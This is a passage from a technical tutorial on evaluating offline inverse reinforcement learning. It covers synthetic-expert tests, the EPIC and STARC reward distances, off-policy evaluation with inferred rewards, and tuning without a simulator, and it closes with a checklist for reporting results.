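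A method can pass this test and still fail on the real expert, because the synthetic experts behave as the model assumes. An analyst can learn more by simulating experts that violate an assumption. Suppose the true gap between the maze's two Q-values is 0.315, and the method assumes $\beta = 5$ but the synthetic mice have $\beta = 2.5$. With a wide prior, the 90% intervals for the gap would contain the true gap in about 36% of datasets with 30 runs and about 2% of those with 100. This shows how much a wrong $\beta$ would matter, but not whether the real mouse's $\beta$ differs from the assumed value.

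### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Synthetic experts also allow a direct comparison between the inferred reward and the true one, but subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can create an arbitrarily large difference without changing which policies it prefers. A tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

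Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to solve this problem. EPIC first removes potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls such a measure a pseudometric, because two different rewards can have distance 0.

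The mouse with a nest and a feeder shows how this works. One reward paid it for staying at the feeder, while a shaped version paid it for going there and penalised leaving. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and all states equally likely, the adjustment gives:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the nest | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |
| Nest to feeder | 0 | 9 | 0.225 |
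| Feeder to nest | 0 | −10 | −0.725 |
| Stay at the feeder | 1 | 0 | 0.725 |

The unadjusted rewards have a correlation of only 0.02. After the adjustment they are identical, so their EPIC distance is 0.

### A small error and a bad policy

A small distance is reassuring only if the comparison covers the transitions that matter. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Their hand-designed Mirage reward matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared it with rewards learned from reward labels, from preferences between trajectories, and by adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's while the learner imitates the expert.

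| Reward function | EPIC distance on expert data | EPIC distance on mixed expert and random data | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from labels | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, by state | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, by state and action | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
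| Mirage | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's data, the distance between Mirage and the true reward is zero apart from sampling error. But a policy trained on Mirage goes to the wrong place and does about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward. The expert never goes near the distant spot, so no amount of expert data would reveal the difference between the two rewards, but adding data from random behaviour does.

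In the adversarial results, the policies trained alongside the two rewards reached returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best in the table, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. A policy that imitates well therefore isn't evidence that its reward is right, even in the same maze.

EPIC comes with a guarantee that makes the role of coverage explicit. The true return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

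$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}$$

times the EPIC distance, where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward. $K$ is large enough that neither reward's best policy ever makes a transition more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the comparison data. If one of these policies needs a transition that the data lack, no such $K$ exists and there is no guarantee. Even with full coverage, the bound can be loose. With all four nest and feeder moves equally common, $K = 4$ and the root-mean-square reward is 0.5, which makes the bound 320 times the distance. The mouse can lose at most 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.03.

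Skalse and colleagues propose STARC, a family of distances that use the environment's transitions and ignore differences in how a reward depends on the next state if the average stays the same, as in the example of the door that earned 1 for opening and −4 for jamming. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this is stricter than agreeing on the best policy. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a user prefers A to B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. An agent following the learned reward goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

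STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the true loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Its absolute values are harder to use. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped equivalent was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance to a random reward was 1.38, so the ranking was still right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that almost all rewards are about 0.5 apart on its own scale, so a distance of 0.4 on that scale would be little better than chance.

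Real recordings don't include the true reward, so neither distance can test the result directly. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and placing more trust in large clusters. Disagreement between methods is a reason to worry, but agreement is weaker evidence, because four methods that all assume $\beta = 5$ can agree on the same wrong reward.

### Estimating returns with the reward under test

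Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how well a new policy would perform. Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded trajectories the new policy would likely follow. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a critic for the new policy on recorded transitions. Both methods use recorded rewards.

An offline IRL dataset contains no rewards, so the analyst has to fill them in with the inferred reward. The estimate then relies on the same reward it is meant to test. The earlier mouse, for example, dislikes gambles and turns right in only 16% of runs. An analyst who ignores its caution infers a payoff of 0.70 on the right, so the learner always turns left.

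| Reward used for scoring | Mouse's mean return | Learner's mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred payoff of 0.70 on the right | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| True mean payoff of 1.5 on the right | 0.95 | 0.90 |

By the offline estimate, the learner improves on the mouse, when in fact it earns less.

The calculation can still reveal a bad policy. If the policy scores poorly under most rewards in the learner's own posterior, the planning or the transition model is at fault. A good score shows that the policy suits the inferred reward, but not that the reward is right.

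### What ten trajectories can show

Even with the right reward, few recordings may be relevant to the learner's policy. Importance sampling weights each trajectory by

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_L(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_E(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_L$ and $\pi_E$ are the learner's and the expert's action probabilities. Giving each recorded return a probability in proportion to its weight produces an estimate of the learner's whole return distribution. If the learner is deterministic, the weight drops to 0 at the first step where the expert did something else, because the recording doesn't show what would have followed the learner's action.

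If the learner agrees with the recorded action at 90% of steps, independently from step to step, it will match about 12% of 20-step trajectories throughout ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). Ten trajectories would contain about 1.2 usable ones on average, with a 27% chance of containing none. At 99% agreement, 82% of trajectories would be usable. In practice, disagreements often cluster, so the analyst should count the matching trajectories instead of relying on the formula. The weights also require the expert's action probabilities, which are only estimates.

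Estimating the worst outcomes is harder still. The worst 5% of ten trajectories is half a trajectory, so the estimated CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is the lowest recorded return, as it is for every $\alpha$ up to 0.1. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten comes from the worst 5% of possible outcomes. If returns are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR is 2.06 below it, so the estimate tends to be too optimistic.

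To have ten trajectories in the tail, an analyst would need about 200 that follow the learner's policy. If only 12% of the recordings match that policy, the analyst would need about 1,600 recordings. A transition model can generate any number of simulated trajectories, but they add no evidence about rare events missing from the recordings. DistIRL's robot experiments used this level of CVaR with ten demonstrations, although a simulator was available to score the resulting policies.

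### Choosing settings without a simulator

Most published results for offline methods come from simulators with known rewards. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) finds that reward-based scores are the most common measures in imitation learning. These scores are useful for comparing algorithms, but someone with only recorded data can't reproduce them.

Using a simulator to choose settings gives a method further information that an offline analyst wouldn't have. Fellows and colleagues report that leading offline reinforcement learning methods rely on undocumented online interaction for tuning. Bajgar and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and weight decay, with at most five tries each, but gave QVIRL the $\beta$ that had generated the demonstrations. Even deciding when to stop training is difficult without the true reward. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate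 Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) calls this blind model selection, and acknowledges that its learned reward may train a good policy but not be well suited to picking the best saved version.

Fellows and colleagues propose a way to tune settings entirely offline when the data include rewards. They first choose the dynamics ensemble's settings to minimise the posterior information loss, while keeping the loss's two parts, prediction error and disagreement, roughly equal. They then fix the ensemble and choose the planner's settings by the median return the ensemble predicts.

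In tests with three random seeds, the predicted returns had an average error of 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for FQE. The HalfCheetah average includes only the dataset sizes at which error and disagreement were in balance. With less data they were out of balance, which was a correct sign that the predictions were unreliable. On Hopper, error and disagreement were in balance, but the predicted returns remained widely spread, which would have given a user reason to wait.

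The same approach can tune other offline algorithms. In 18 of 28 tuning tasks, its predicted returns had a strong, statistically significant correlation with the true returns across hyperparameter settings. Ten tasks allowed a comparison with off-policy evaluation. The approach achieved such a correlation in six of them, FQE in four, and three other estimators in at most one each. An online tuning method needed between 5,000 and 36,000 interactions to match the settings chosen offline on four tasks, and didn't match them on a fifth.

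Only part of this works without recorded rewards:

- The posterior information loss has one term for next states and another for rewards. An analyst can estimate the next-state term from held-out transitions, but has no data for the reward term.
- Predicted return can help to choose a planner for a fixed set of sampled rewards, because this tests how well the planner optimises them.
- It can't choose the settings of the reward inference. Doubling every reward doubles the predicted return without improving the policy, so this criterion would favour whichever prior allows the largest rewards.
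- Held-out likelihood can choose settings that change the predicted actions, such as the size of a network. It can't choose between the two priors that put the mouse's right port at 0.17 and 1.22, because both predict the same turns.

The bound on regret doesn't carry over to an inferred reward either. If the inferred reward is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, using it to choose a policy can add up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the regret. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 could add 20, and the recordings don't provide a value for $\varepsilon$.

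### A checklist for an offline result

A report on an offline IRL result should include:

- the number of trajectories, how many the analyst held out, and how many agree with the learner's policy from start to finish;
- held-out likelihood next to a uniform guess and behavioural cloning, with standard errors across trajectories as well as training runs;
- the assumed $\beta$, discount factor, risk measure and prior, and how the chosen policy changes when each of them does;
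- interval coverage on synthetic experts, including some that break the model's assumptions;
- the share of the policy's predicted visits that fall outside the recorded states and actions;
- every use of a simulator or a known reward, including for tuning and for deciding when to stop training.

Several results should make an analyst hesitate to use the policy:

- The reward posterior is narrow for states that no recording reaches.
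- Changing the prior changes the policy but leaves the held-out likelihood the same.
- The transition model's prediction error is much larger than the disagreement within its ensemble.
- A new policy trained on the inferred reward behaves differently from the one that learned alongside it.
- The predicted return is far above the expert's, and most of the gain comes from places the expert never visited.

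Offline demonstrations alone can't establish that the inferred reward is the expert's own, or that the learner outperforms the expert under the true reward. They also can't show that a 90% interval has 90% coverage for real experts, that rare disasters are as rare as the model predicts, or that the reward will still lead to good behaviour after the environment changes. These claims need evidence from outside the recordings, such as measured rewards, a trial run or the judgement of someone who knows the task.
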